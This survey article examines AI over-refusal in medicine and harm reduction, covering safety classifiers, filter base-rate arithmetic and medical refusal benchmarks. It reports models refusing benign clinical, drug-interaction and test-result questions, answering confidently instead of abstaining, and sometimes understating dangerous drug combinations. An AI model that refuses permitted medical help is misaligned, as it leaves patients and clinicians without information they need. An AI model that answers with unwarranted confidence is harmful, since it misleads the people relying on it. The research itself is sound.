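# Over-refusal in medicine, mental health, security research and other dual-use domains

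## What over-refusal means in a dual-use domain

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, because people who mean harm will sometimes use a system that is open to the public. A response is a refusal if it openly declines the request or leaves out the substance of what the user asked for. Over-refusal, or false refusal, is the refusal of a request that the assistant could have met without serious risk.

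A nurse, a parent who has just found an open bottle on the floor, or a poisoner could ask an AI assistant, "How much paracetamol is dangerous for a small child?" Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives a similar example: a question about the tactics of people who prey on children, which might come from "a malicious actor or a worried parent". Refusing the paracetamol question keeps the nurse and the parent from an answer they need but barely hinders the poisoner, who can find the figures in ordinary medical references. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the ability to cause harm that an answer adds to what someone could already do. Here the uplift is low and most of the people asking have good reasons, so a refusal is probably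 a mistake.

Much of the research literature uses easier cases. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, defines it as the refusal of a harmless query that superficially resembles a malicious one, and gives the example of a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Answering that question puts nobody at risk, whoever asks. The paracetamol question is different because the answer could in principle help a killer. Calling its refusal an over-refusal requires judging who is likely to be asking, how much the answer adds and how bad the worst outcome would be. People can reasonably disagree about these judgements, so over-refusal is harder to count in medicine or computer security than in questions about video games.

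### The forms a refusal takes

A hard refusal is an outright no, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." In a soft refusal, the model deflects, stays generic or only recommends a professional, as in "Medicines can harm children, so please speak to a pharmacist." Neither gives the parent with the open bottle any useful information. A safe completion gives as much help as is safe and withholds only the dangerous detail. For the paracetamol question, it could explain that the danger depends on the child's weight and urge the parent to call a poison line without waiting for symptoms, but leave out the lethal amount. Abstention looks like a refusal, but the model abstains because it lacks knowledge or evidence, as in "I have no reliable figures for that brand of syrup."

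The term safe completion comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained its GPT-5 model to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that gives a reason and points to alternatives. In one stage of the training, a scoring system gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is the product:

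*r* = *h* × *s*

A plainly dangerous answer has a safety score (*s*) of 0, so it gets no reward, however useful it is. "I can't help" may be perfectly safe, but its helpfulness score (*h*) is low, so it also gets little reward. The most useful answer that stays within the rules gets the highest reward. When the rules forbid a direct answer, useful alternatives count towards *h*.

Whether an answer is a safe completion or a soft refusal depends partly on the reader. An answer that leaves out the numbers may give a parent everything they need, but it is a polite soft refusal to a nurse who asked for them.

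Abstention causes a different problem, because a count of refusals can easily include it. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models about political figures and used another model to mark which replies were refusals. Their example of a refusal written by the model itself is a reply saying that it has no access to actual data on people. Taken literally, that reply means the model doesn't know. A clinician who gets such a reply needs to know whether it is an abstention or a refusal on safety grounds, because better sources would fix only the abstention.

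### The model and the filter

A refusal can come from the model itself or from outside it. Developers train the model to decline certain requests by rewarding it for doing so, and it then words its refusals in varying ways. Many services also run a safety classifier, a separate program that screens prompts or answers and can block them regardless of how the main model would have responded. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such filters. The company wrote plain-language rules about what to allow (help with college chemistry homework) and what to block (help with making chemical weapons), generated artificial examples from the rules, and trained the classifiers on those examples. In the newer version, a detector that needs little computing power monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier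 for the final decision.

Users often cannot tell whether a classifier blocked their request or the model refused it. Both outcomes reach the programmer's software under the same label, "refusal", according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers who build on Anthropic's models. A second field can name the classifier and briefly explain the block, but it is sometimes empty, and it goes to the software, not the user. The block comes with no message for the user, and Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, another page for programmers, tells them to write one themselves. The message a nurse reads in a hospital app may therefore have been written by the app's developer.

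Sometimes the user sees no refusal. Developers can have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, take over when the classifier blocks Claude Fable 5. If the block comes before any text has appeared, the stream starts with the older model's reply. The developer can detect the switch from the model name and usage record returned with the reply, but nothing in the text marks it, so the user may get a weaker answer without learning that the classifier blocked the first model.

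Outsiders have to infer whether a refusal comes from a filter or from the model's training. Noels and colleagues assumed that error messages, and identical denials given to many different prompts, come from a filter, and that refusals in varied wording come from training. This is a sensible rule of thumb, though a model can also learn a stock phrase. The origin matters to users because a model may change its response when they explain why they are asking, while a classifier may go on blocking. Bricken and colleagues warn that resending the same conversation to the same model will set off the block again, because the offending text is still in the history. The origin also matters for measurement, because a researcher who tests a model with its filters off will miss refusals that the public meets every day. For that reason, Noels and colleagues ran Google's Gemini a second time with its default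 filters on.

### Topic, wording, purpose and uplift

Whichever part of the system makes the decision, it can react to at least four features of a request, and they often come apart.

The bluntest criterion for refusal is the topic of the request. Yuan and colleagues give "never answer virology requests" as an example of excessive caution, since such a rule refuses a student revising for an exam as well as a would-be bioterrorist. Developers sometimes accept this knowingly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a biology filter that reacts to laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms, and Bricken and colleagues say the safeguards are "deliberately conservative" and will sometimes catch benign work.

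A model that judges a request by its wording can err in both directions. It can refuse a question about a video game because it contains the word "kill", or answer a risky request because it is phrased in technical language. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two prompts that asked for the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic material. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that asked more bluntly. Since the prompts differed only in wording, at least one of those responses must be wrong.

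A human expert would most like to know the user's purpose. Anthropic says Claude should answer a question about how to whittle a knife, but not if the user adds that the knife is for killing their sister. But most people give no reason, and a person with a bad reason can invent a good one, so the system has to guess the purpose from the text.

A test based on uplift focuses on the answer rather than the person asking. Under OpenAI's older policy on wrongdoing, the model was supposed to refuse prompts that sought advice on committing a crime or too closely resembled such a request. According to Yuan and colleagues, the test under the revised policy is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Anthropic's constitution applies similar reasoning to a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. In its example of 1,000 people sending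 that message, most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is freely available, so Claude can probably tell them what to keep apart and why. A request for step-by-step instructions for making the gas deserves more hesitation, even if the user could find them elsewhere. Anthropic therefore considers both uplift and the wording of the request, including what it suggests about purpose.

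Telling these influences apart takes a careful experiment, because if the malicious prompts in a test are also more technical than the benign ones, a model that refuses them may be reacting to the technical language. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by writing benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task, while keeping the topic, the kind of help and the level of detail as constant as possible. They added four paraphrases of each ambiguous version and tested 20 models on the resulting 805 prompts, in 115 sets. Changing only the wording of an ambiguous prompt often changed the response from safe to unsafe, or the reverse. The models also responded more safely to requests for plans and procedures than to requests for explanations or troubleshooting. One possible explanation is that they have learned to look for requests that resemble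 step-by-step instructions, and miss the risk in explaining why something fails.

The same experiment is also relevant to safe completion. Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe surprisingly often. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task, and then gave concrete help with that task, were unsafe much less often. Vagueness therefore protects less than it appears to, and it deprives legitimate users of the detail they came for. All these results depend on the judgement of another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the responses for harm.

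Over-refusal takes a different form in each professional field, but it usually comes from confusing two of these four features, or a similar pair. A security analyst who needs a description of an attack triggers safeguards meant for attackers. A novelist's murder scene has the same topic as a murder plan. In medicine, the user may be the one who is confused, unable to tell whether the assistant doesn't know the answer or won't give it.

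### Why most refusals can fall on legitimate users

When malicious questions are rare, even a fairly accurate filter will block more legitimate questions than malicious ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant receives a million questions on a sensitive subject, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. A filter that blocks 90% of the malicious questions and 2% of the rest would correctly block 900 and wrongly block 19,980, so about 96% of its refusals would fall on legitimate users.

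In general, if *b* is the share of ill-meant questions, *d* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of legitimate questions that it stops by mistake, the proportion of refusals that are mistaken is

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]

With *d* at 90% and *f* at 2%, the result depends heavily on *b*:

| Ill-meant questions | Rightly stopped | Wrongly stopped | Refusals that fall on legitimate users |
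|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 96% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 17% |

The two kinds of refusal are equally common when about 2.2% of questions are asked with harmful intent. Few developers know the share for a given question, and it surely differs between a hospital's internal tool and an anonymous public website.

A better filter helps, but less than one might expect. The paper *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical in which 0.1% of interactions are attacks, and the defence stops 90% of them while wrongly interrupting one benign interaction in a thousand. Only 47.4% of its interventions would stop an attack.

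Real filters wrongly block benign questions at rates both above and below the invented 2%. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports a test of four filters on 1,000 benign clinical questions and 1,100 high-risk medical ones. Three wrongly blocked between 3.8% and 7.4% of the benign questions. The fourth, OpenAI's moderation filter, wrongly blocked only 0.2%, but it caught only 46.0% of the high-risk ones. If the filter in the example had those last two rates, and 0.1% of questions were ill-meant, it would make 460 correct refusals and 1,998 mistaken ones, so 81% of its refusals would still be mistakes.

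Whether to use the filter also depends on how much harm a right refusal prevents and how much a wrong one causes. The first row of the table has about 22 wrong refusals for every right one, so the filter is worth having if a right refusal prevents, on average, more than 22 times the harm that a wrong one causes. That is easy to believe for instructions that could help someone make a nerve agent, but doubtful for the paracetamol question, since the poisoner can look the figure up and a worried parent may lose time that matters. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm, and can carry out others even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

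### How the choice of test questions changes the rate

A refusal rate depends on the questions as well as the system, so researchers who pick prompts because they look dangerous will find far more refusals than ordinary users meet. Two widely used tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, consist by design of prompts that are harmless in context but contain what *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) calls "superficially risky language". The hardest part of *Health-ORSC-Bench*, a medical test by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), contains only prompts that at least 10 of 30 models had already refused, so high rates there partly reflect how the prompts were chosen. Harder questions can also raise the rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA,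 which consists of much harder specialist questions. On harmless queries in general, Anthropic puts the refusals added by this version at 0.38%, and the newer version's rate at 0.05% over a month of real traffic. A low overall figure can hide a high one for chemists, who make up a small part of the traffic and ask the questions that are hardest for filters to classify.

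## Clinical questions from patients and clinicians

Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks an AI assistant whether she can add ibuprofen for a sore back. A doctor might decline to answer straight away, because the answer depends on her kidneys, her other medicines and whether she is pregnant. An assistant that declines because it lacks this information is abstaining, but it could also decline because it treats questions about drugs as risky, even though nothing about this one is dangerous.

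Medicine needs abstention because a confident guess can injure someone. Lesaca (2026), in *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer*, gives examples of missing facts that should make a clinical tool pause, including kidney function, the stage of a pregnancy and the QT interval (a measurement from a heart trace that some drugs lengthen dangerously). A good abstention names the missing fact so that the user can supply it or order a test. A mistaken refusal on safety grounds doesn't identify anything the user could supply, and it can also mislead. The woman with the sore back may conclude that the two medicines are dangerous together, or that nobody knows whether they are.

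### Borderline prompts in Health-ORSC-Bench

The highest refusal rates in medicine come from Health-ORSC-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues released in January 2026. Its 31,920 prompts are meant to be benign but close to the border of what a model should refuse.

The researchers took 2,306 harmful health-related prompts from seven existing safety datasets and used GPT-5 to sort them into seven categories: self-harm, drug abuse, mental abuse, breaches of health privacy, medical misinformation, unqualified medical advice, and biological or chemical harm. Kimi-K2, a Chinese model with few safety restrictions, then rewrote them as 39,886 supposedly benign prompts. Seven models built to detect harmful content screened the results, and the researchers kept the prompts that at least four classified as harmless.

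Sixteen people with some health knowledge sorted 196 of the harmful original prompts into the seven categories, and a majority agreed on 92% of items. This supports the category labels, but the human check didn't cover the rewritten prompts, so it doesn't establish that they are benign. Some may still be harmful, because Kimi-K2 was instructed to "retain the original prompt intention" while avoiding any mention of harm or risk and writing in the style of scientific research.

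One prompt is a request for a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". Dermoscopy is the examination of skin under magnification, and melanocytic growths include moles and melanomas, so the prompt seems to be about recolouring skin images to support a false diagnosis. Fifteen of the 30 models refused, perhaps rightly. A second prompt, about how a breathing specialist's claims shift what lay people believe about climate and breathing, looks more like a case of over-refusal. Twenty-one models refused it, but GPT-5 treated it as a question about rhetoric and answered.

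Zhang and colleagues sorted the prompts by how many of the 30 models refused them. Fewer than four refusals made a prompt Easy, five to nine made it Medium, and ten or more put it in the Hard set of about 1,000. The rates on the Hard set are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often patients meet a refusal. These are the percentages of Hard prompts that seven of the models refused, for five of the categories and overall:

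| Model | Biological and chemical harm | Medical misinformation | Mental abuse | Self-harm | Unqualified medical advice | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.0 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 68.3 | 61.4 | 77.5 | 52.7 | 66.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 25.6 | 70.0 | 79.0 | 62.0 | 78.2 | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.5 | 41.7 | 38.2 | 36.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
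| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.7 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 39.4 | 52.7 | 46.9 |
| Meditron-7B | 4.1 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The models differ in which subjects they refuse most often. Claude Opus 4.1 refused biological and chemical prompts about twice as often as misinformation prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro refused misinformation prompts three times as often as biological and chemical ones. Every model received the same prompts, so these differences probably reflect what each developer worried about in training. The table describes the situation in late 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

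A low refusal rate isn't always a good sign. Qwen-Max refused almost none of the Hard prompts, but it also refused fewer of the harmful originals than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Meditron-7B, a small model with extra training on medical text, rarely refused, but few of its answers were useful.

To measure usefulness, Zhang and colleagues had another model, Grok-4, judge whether each response was safe and then grade the safe ones. The lowest grade was for responses of no value, such as a flat refusal. Next came general safety education, then partial answers or concrete alternatives, and finally full answers. The safe completion rate is the share of all responses that earned one of the top two grades:

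safe completion rate = (partial answers + full answers) / all responses

A response that offers only general wellbeing advice is a soft refusal and counts as a failure. On the Hard set, Qwen-Max scored about 70% and Meditron-7B less than 10%.

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had high rates of both safe completion and refusal. This seems contradictory, but it is probably because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. A response that begins "I can't help with that" and then offers a good alternative would count as a refusal in the search and as a partial answer in Grok-4's grading. Some of the refusals in the table may therefore be safe completions. Grok-4 also judged the intention behind each prompt and labeled some of the supposedly benign Hard prompts malicious.

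### Ordinary medical questions

Models hardly ever refuse ordinary medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) describes a test in nine languages that 23 physicians and other medical experts helped to build. Part of it counts refusals among 3,600 open-ended answers from each of four models, 400 per language. GPT-4o refused 16 questions (0.44%), GPT-5.4 refused two (0.06%), o4-mini refused one (0.03%), and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

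Fourteen of GPT-4o's 16 refusals came in Swahili or Zulu, and none in English. The counts are small, but they suggest that the model's refusals depended partly on the language of the question. Bad answers are a much bigger problem than refusals for speakers of these languages. Across the ten models graded on open-ended answers, 10.3% of answers in English and 59.7% in Zulu scored below 3 out of 5. GPT-5.4 was an exception and did as well in Thai, Swahili and Zulu as in the other six languages.

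Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found no refusals in a sample of model answers to medical questions, some of which involved toxic substances. They took 203 questions comparing medical treatments, each accompanied by the clinical trials that answer it. They replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the trials, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models answered the altered questions. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag refusals in 1,600 randomly chosen answers, counting responses that gave only disclaimers or general safety advice. It flagged none, and its judgements looked reasonable when the researchers checked 100 by hand.

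These results are compatible with those of Health-ORSC-Bench, which tested some of the same models. o4-mini refused 60.3% of the Hard prompts but only one of the 3,600 questions in HealMed. GPT-5 mini refused 74.2% of the Hard prompts, but when Mo and colleagues asked it whether the nerve agent sarin improved patients' health more than support for self-management, it replied that the results were the same.

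Most of the gap comes from the choice of questions, since HealMed used existing collections of medical questions rather than prompts written to provoke refusals. If one ordinary question in 2,000 resembled a Hard prompt, and o4-mini answered all the others, it would refuse about 0.03% of questions overall, which is the HealMed figure. The counting rules widen the gap because Health-ORSC-Bench counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase, while HealMed counted only explicit refusals with no substantive information.

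The form of the request probably matters too. The questions about mustard gas looked like a routine review of clinical trials, and many of the prompts demanded an answer in a fixed format. Mo and colleagues observed that models tended to follow the format and continue. A patient's question about drug use or self-harm has a more ordinary subject than mustard gas as a medical treatment, but it looks more like the requests that developers train models to refuse. The refusal rate of 0.06% across all of medicine is therefore a poor guide to how often models refuse such questions.

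### Answering without knowing

The lack of refusals in Mo and colleagues' experiment is hardly reassuring, because a model ought to object when it reads a trial that presents mustard gas as a treatment. In the multiple-choice version, the models could have answered "Uncertain", but most didn't. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, read an altered trial on children with ear infections and concluded that a hammer relieved their pain better than a placebo. The models answered "Uncertain" more often when told to be sceptical, but they did so for the genuine treatments as well. Even under that instruction, the substituted treatments raised each model's rate of "Uncertain" by less than 13 percentage points on average.

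The models' behavior is partly defensible, because a user who supplies trial reports generally wants a faithful summary of them. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually stick to the evidence they are given. But a doctor who came across the hammer would at least ask whether the report contained a mistake.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, tested abstention more directly. Their benchmark, MedQAbstain, takes multiple-choice questions from existing medical tests and replaces the correct answer with the option "I abstain", which the prompt presents as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. All the medical options are wrong, so the model should always abstain. Leading models rarely did, even when the researchers hid the question.

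Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) report slightly more hopeful results from a similar benchmark in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They also found that accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain, but models abstained more often when given an explicit option to do so. Adding this option helped far more than altering the questions, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. The two studies' results are consistent if the option raises the abstention rate from a very low starting point.

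Both benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which may push a model to pick an answer. In a conversation, it could ask for the missing fact instead. But when Mo and colleagues left out the trial reports, the models expressed uncertainty less often in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones.

Part of the cause may be how developers and researchers score models. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess has some chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none, so guessing always pays. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a radiology test that scores differently. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, an equally confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a confident answer is worth on average

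*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The change in scoring also alters the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy in the test, but Claude Fable 5 led on the measure that penalises confident mistakes.

Many medical errors do more harm than a correct answer does good. If a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as a right one gains, answering is worthwhile only when

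*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

The model should answer if it is more than 50% sure when *k* is 1, and more than 90% sure when *k* is 9. Lesaca argues for weighting errors by their consequences, which amounts to using a different *k* for different questions. *k* would be low for an explanation of how a disease works and high for a child's drug dose, so no single rate of abstention could be right for both.

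### The clinical tool that declined 19% of questions

UpToDate Expert AI, a tool made for clinicians, seems to decline questions much more often than general models do. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. It compared UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, another tool for clinicians, with three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). Part of the study used 100 real questions that doctors had put to the hospital's own GPT system. UpToDate Expert AI declined 19% of them and the general models between 1% and 3%, according to *Medicine*, an article by Dennstädt for the German technology site Heise. With a sample of 100, the tool's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 28%.

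Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. UpToDate Expert AI had the lowest average, 3.17, and Gemini the highest, 3.62. The differences between the systems' safety ratings were not statistically significant.

*Ouch*, an article in The Medical Republic, mentions the 19% alongside 52 errors that reviewers flagged in OpenEvidence's answers, and there it looks like a plain failure. On this reading, a doctor with a patient in the room asked a question and got no answer, while three general chatbots could answer nearly every time. Lesaca, a psychiatrist, suggests the same figure may reflect prudence, because important facts about real patients are often missing and a tool that stops may protect them from a plausible but unsafe answer. Lesaca wants evaluators to check whether information was missing, whether the risk was high, and whether the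 tool pointed the doctor somewhere safe before they score each refusal as a failure.

The tool's design suggests a third explanation. According to *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care*, a document by Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues from the company behind UpToDate, Expert AI is allowed to draw only on UpToDate's own articles and should avoid responding if it finds no relevant one. Lesaca has in mind a tool that abstains because it has too little information about the patient. Expert AI may also abstain because UpToDate's editors haven't written up an answer, even if that answer is well established in medicine.

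The restriction is useful because claims from outside the library can sound plausible and be hard to check. Dardas and colleagues examined 15,681 claims in the tool's answers and found that 608, or 3.9%, might have come from outside the library, which is close to the check's own error rate. They also report that two general models left out important information more often than Expert AI did. However, the company was testing its own product, and the document gives no refusal rate.

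The best test of whether the refusals were prudent or a failure would be how the physicians rated the general models' answers to the 19 questions that Expert AI declined. If those answers were good, the refusals withheld useful information from doctors and prevented little harm, but if they were bad, Expert AI was right to decline. The similar overall safety ratings slightly favor the first possibility, though an average over 100 questions could easily hide a few dangerous answers.

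The makers of both clinical tools criticized the study. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, since the researchers had published only some of the questions. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and asked for a retraction, but Oermann stood by the study. Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, found the part with real questions the most convincing, though Ghassemi thought that fluent, conversational answers would give the general models an advantage with the physicians. The complaint about the sample matters most for the 19% figure, because doctors had typed these questions into a general chatbot and may never have taken some of them to a reference work.

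A later study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion about OpenEvidence. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points, while none of the three general models won more often than it lost. Spichak notes that OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the physicians. In both studies, the winner was the kind of system whose users had supplied the real questions. This can't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also came first in the later study on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark on which it had trailed the general models in the *Nature Medicine* study. Feng and colleagues didn't test UpToDate Expert AI, so their results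 neither confirm nor contradict the 19%.

### Disclaimers, "see a doctor" and unread test results

Counts of outright refusals can miss soft refusals, in which a disclaimer or the advice to see a doctor replaces the answer. When the same sentence accompanies a real answer, it only takes the reader a few extra seconds. Mo and colleagues made this distinction, but under HealMed's stricter definition of refusal, a vague but polite response could count as an answer. The HealMed refusal rates are therefore best read as minimums.

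Advice to see a doctor is sometimes the most useful thing an assistant can write, as when someone describes crushing chest pain. It is less useful to a patient who already has an appointment in two weeks and wants to know what a cholesterol result means, and it is no use to a doctor asking on a patient's behalf.

Requests to interpret test results can also resemble misuse. Health-ORSC-Bench's definition of health privacy violations includes "Requests to interpret someone else's medical information", which covers both a snooping employer and a daughter trying to understand her father's blood test. GPT-5 refused 69.3% of the Hard prompts in this category, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 34.1%. These prompts derive from harmful requests, so the rates don't measure how often the daughter would be refused, but they do suggest that her chances depend on which assistant she uses.

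Caution is more justified with medical images, because a confident misreading can send a patient home with an untreated fracture or tumour. But a blanket refusal to read X-rays ignores the difference between an obvious fracture and a faint shadow. The radiology test that The Decoder describes rewards a model for reading the images it can and answering "I don't know" for the others.

Much less is known about what soft refusals do to people. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated refusals may drive users to less reliable sources. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. The studies described above graded what the systems wrote and didn't follow what patients or doctors did next. More broadly, Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence that any of these clinical systems will improve patient outcomes.

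Clinicians may be able to work around a refusal more easily than patients. Rodman, a physician, told Spichak about using OpenEvidence for simple lookups and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A doctor who works like this can take a declined question to another tool and judge whether the answer makes sense. A patient can also try another chatbot, but is less able to spot a bad answer.

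A disclaimer on a medical answer might persuade someone with a serious symptom to get help, but it might also send a healthy person to a clinic unnecessarily. People who see the same disclaimer under every answer may stop reading it. A randomised trial could separate these effects by giving some patients an answer with a disclaimer, some the same answer without one, and some only the advice to "see a doctor", then recording who sought care and who needed it.

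## Drug doses, overdose and harm reduction

Some of the numbers that clinicians and parents need to use drugs safely and treat overdoses could also help someone planning to harm themselves. Pharmacists check prescriptions against the maximum dose for the patient. Emergency doctors use a drug's toxic threshold to decide who needs an antidote and who can go home. Palliative nurses need to know how far to raise a dying patient's morphine dose and which other medicines make morphine riskier. Parents of a feverish child need to know how long to wait before giving another dose of medicine.

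An assistant often can't tell who is asking, as with the question about paracetamol and a small child. But people trying to avoid harm, with professionals as the main exception, mostly want to know whether they are in danger and what to do next, and an assistant can often explain both without giving the toxic threshold.

### An accidental double dose

Suppose an adult writes, "I forgot I'd had my paracetamol and took it again an hour later. Is that dangerous?"

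A hard refusal might read, "I can't give advice about overdoses." This doesn't answer the question, and it introduces a frightening word the user hadn't used. The user might panic, or might ignore the reply and take the next dose on schedule, which would make the problem worse.

A referral-only response, such as "Please speak to a doctor or pharmacist", is sound but incomplete advice, because the user still has to work out whether to call tonight or on Monday. Someone who feels well will probably wait. That is risky after a paracetamol overdose, because serious liver damage can take a day or more to cause obvious symptoms and the antidote works best early.

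A safe completion would explain that one extra dose is unlikely to harm a healthy adult whose total for the day is still within the maximum on the packet, and advise against taking any more for now. It would suggest checking cold and flu remedies, many of which contain the same drug. It would tell the user to call a poison line straight away, even without symptoms, if the total is uncertain or above the maximum, if a child took the medicine, or if the person has liver disease, weighs very little or drinks heavily. Emergency care is needed for confusion, yellow skin or repeated vomiting, and for any deliberate overdose, whatever the amount.

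This answer leaves out the toxic threshold, but the user hardly needs it, since poison line staff will work out the risk from the person's weight, the amount taken and the timing. Someone planning self-harm would learn little from the answer except reasons to get help.

### What people who use drugs ask about

Harm reduction is health practice that makes a risky behaviour less dangerous without requiring people to stop it. It is part of mainstream public health. SAMHSA, the US federal agency for substance use and mental health, published its *Harm Reduction Framework* in 2023, and Peckham and Hill, in *Harm reduction for people who use drugs*, teach pharmacy students to counsel patients on harm reduction. The International AIDS Society's *Harm reduction & HIV* lists services that include clean needles, substitute opioids such as methadone, and naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses.

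People who use drugs often ask about interactions. Opioids, alcohol and benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Xanax) all slow breathing, so a combination can kill someone who would have survived each drug alone. People also ask how long to wait between doses. Those who feel nothing after a first dose often take a second just before the first peaks. Other questions are about test strips, which can detect fentanyl, a very strong opioid, in a pill sold as something else, but don't measure how much is there. People also ask about naloxone, which can wear off before the opioid does and has no effect on alcohol or benzodiazepines.

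A model should sometimes abstain on these subjects. Nobody can safely identify a street pill from a description of its colour and markings, so a model asked to do so should say that and give advice on testing. Replying only "I can't help with illegal drugs" avoids a guess but also leaves out the testing advice.

### HRIPBench

In *HRIPBench*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,160 questions of this kind. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract most of the questions and answers from published harm-reduction resources. There were 1,638 yes-or-no questions about safety, such as whether someone can safely drive after taking a particular drug, and 372 that asked for a quantity, such as a dose or the time a drug takes to work. The other 150 asked whether it was safe to mix two substances, and the correct answer was the risk level given by TripSit, a harm-reduction wiki.

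The researchers counted how many questions received a valid answer in the requested form, and separately how many answers were right. They then repeated the test after adding relevant passages from the harm-reduction resources to each prompt. These are the percentages for six of the models:

| Model | All questions answered | Answered with passages added | Yes-or-no accuracy | Accuracy with passages added |
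|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| o3-mini | 99.0 | 99.6 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 99.4 | 99.1 | 86.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 96.4 | 59.1 | 81.7 | 87.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.5 | 71.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| OpenBio-70B | 95.6 | 90.6 | 59.0 | 55.1 |

Most models rarely failed to answer, but the set-up made refusals less likely. The prompt for the yes-or-no questions described the task as harm reduction and required a "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. Someone typing a question into a chatbot at a party would provide neither, so models could refuse more often in real use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

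Gemma-3-27B was the clearest exception. It answered nearly all the questions about safety and mixing, but only 33.3% of those about quantities, and 6.2% once the passages were added. Most of the failures were empty responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that mentions of illegal drugs may have triggered the model's safety training, or that the extra text made the instructions harder to follow. Safety training is a plausible reason for the model to fail mainly on quantities, but an empty response isn't enough to establish the cause.

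Wrong answers were more common than missing ones, and most of them were too cautious. OpenBio-70B, a medical model, answered "No" to most of the yes-or-no questions, and these responses counted as answers. The published error rates imply that when GPT-4.1 got one of these questions wrong, nearly nine times in ten it called something unsafe that the resources describe as safe. An assistant that calls nearly everything unsafe doesn't help someone who will take a drug anyway choose the less dangerous option.

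Other errors underestimated the risk. TripSit rates combining opioids with ketamine as dangerous because a person who passes out may choke on vomit, but o4-mini called the risk low "under careful medical supervision", which someone taking the drugs at home doesn't have. Adding the passages eliminated such severe underestimates, but milder ones became more common.

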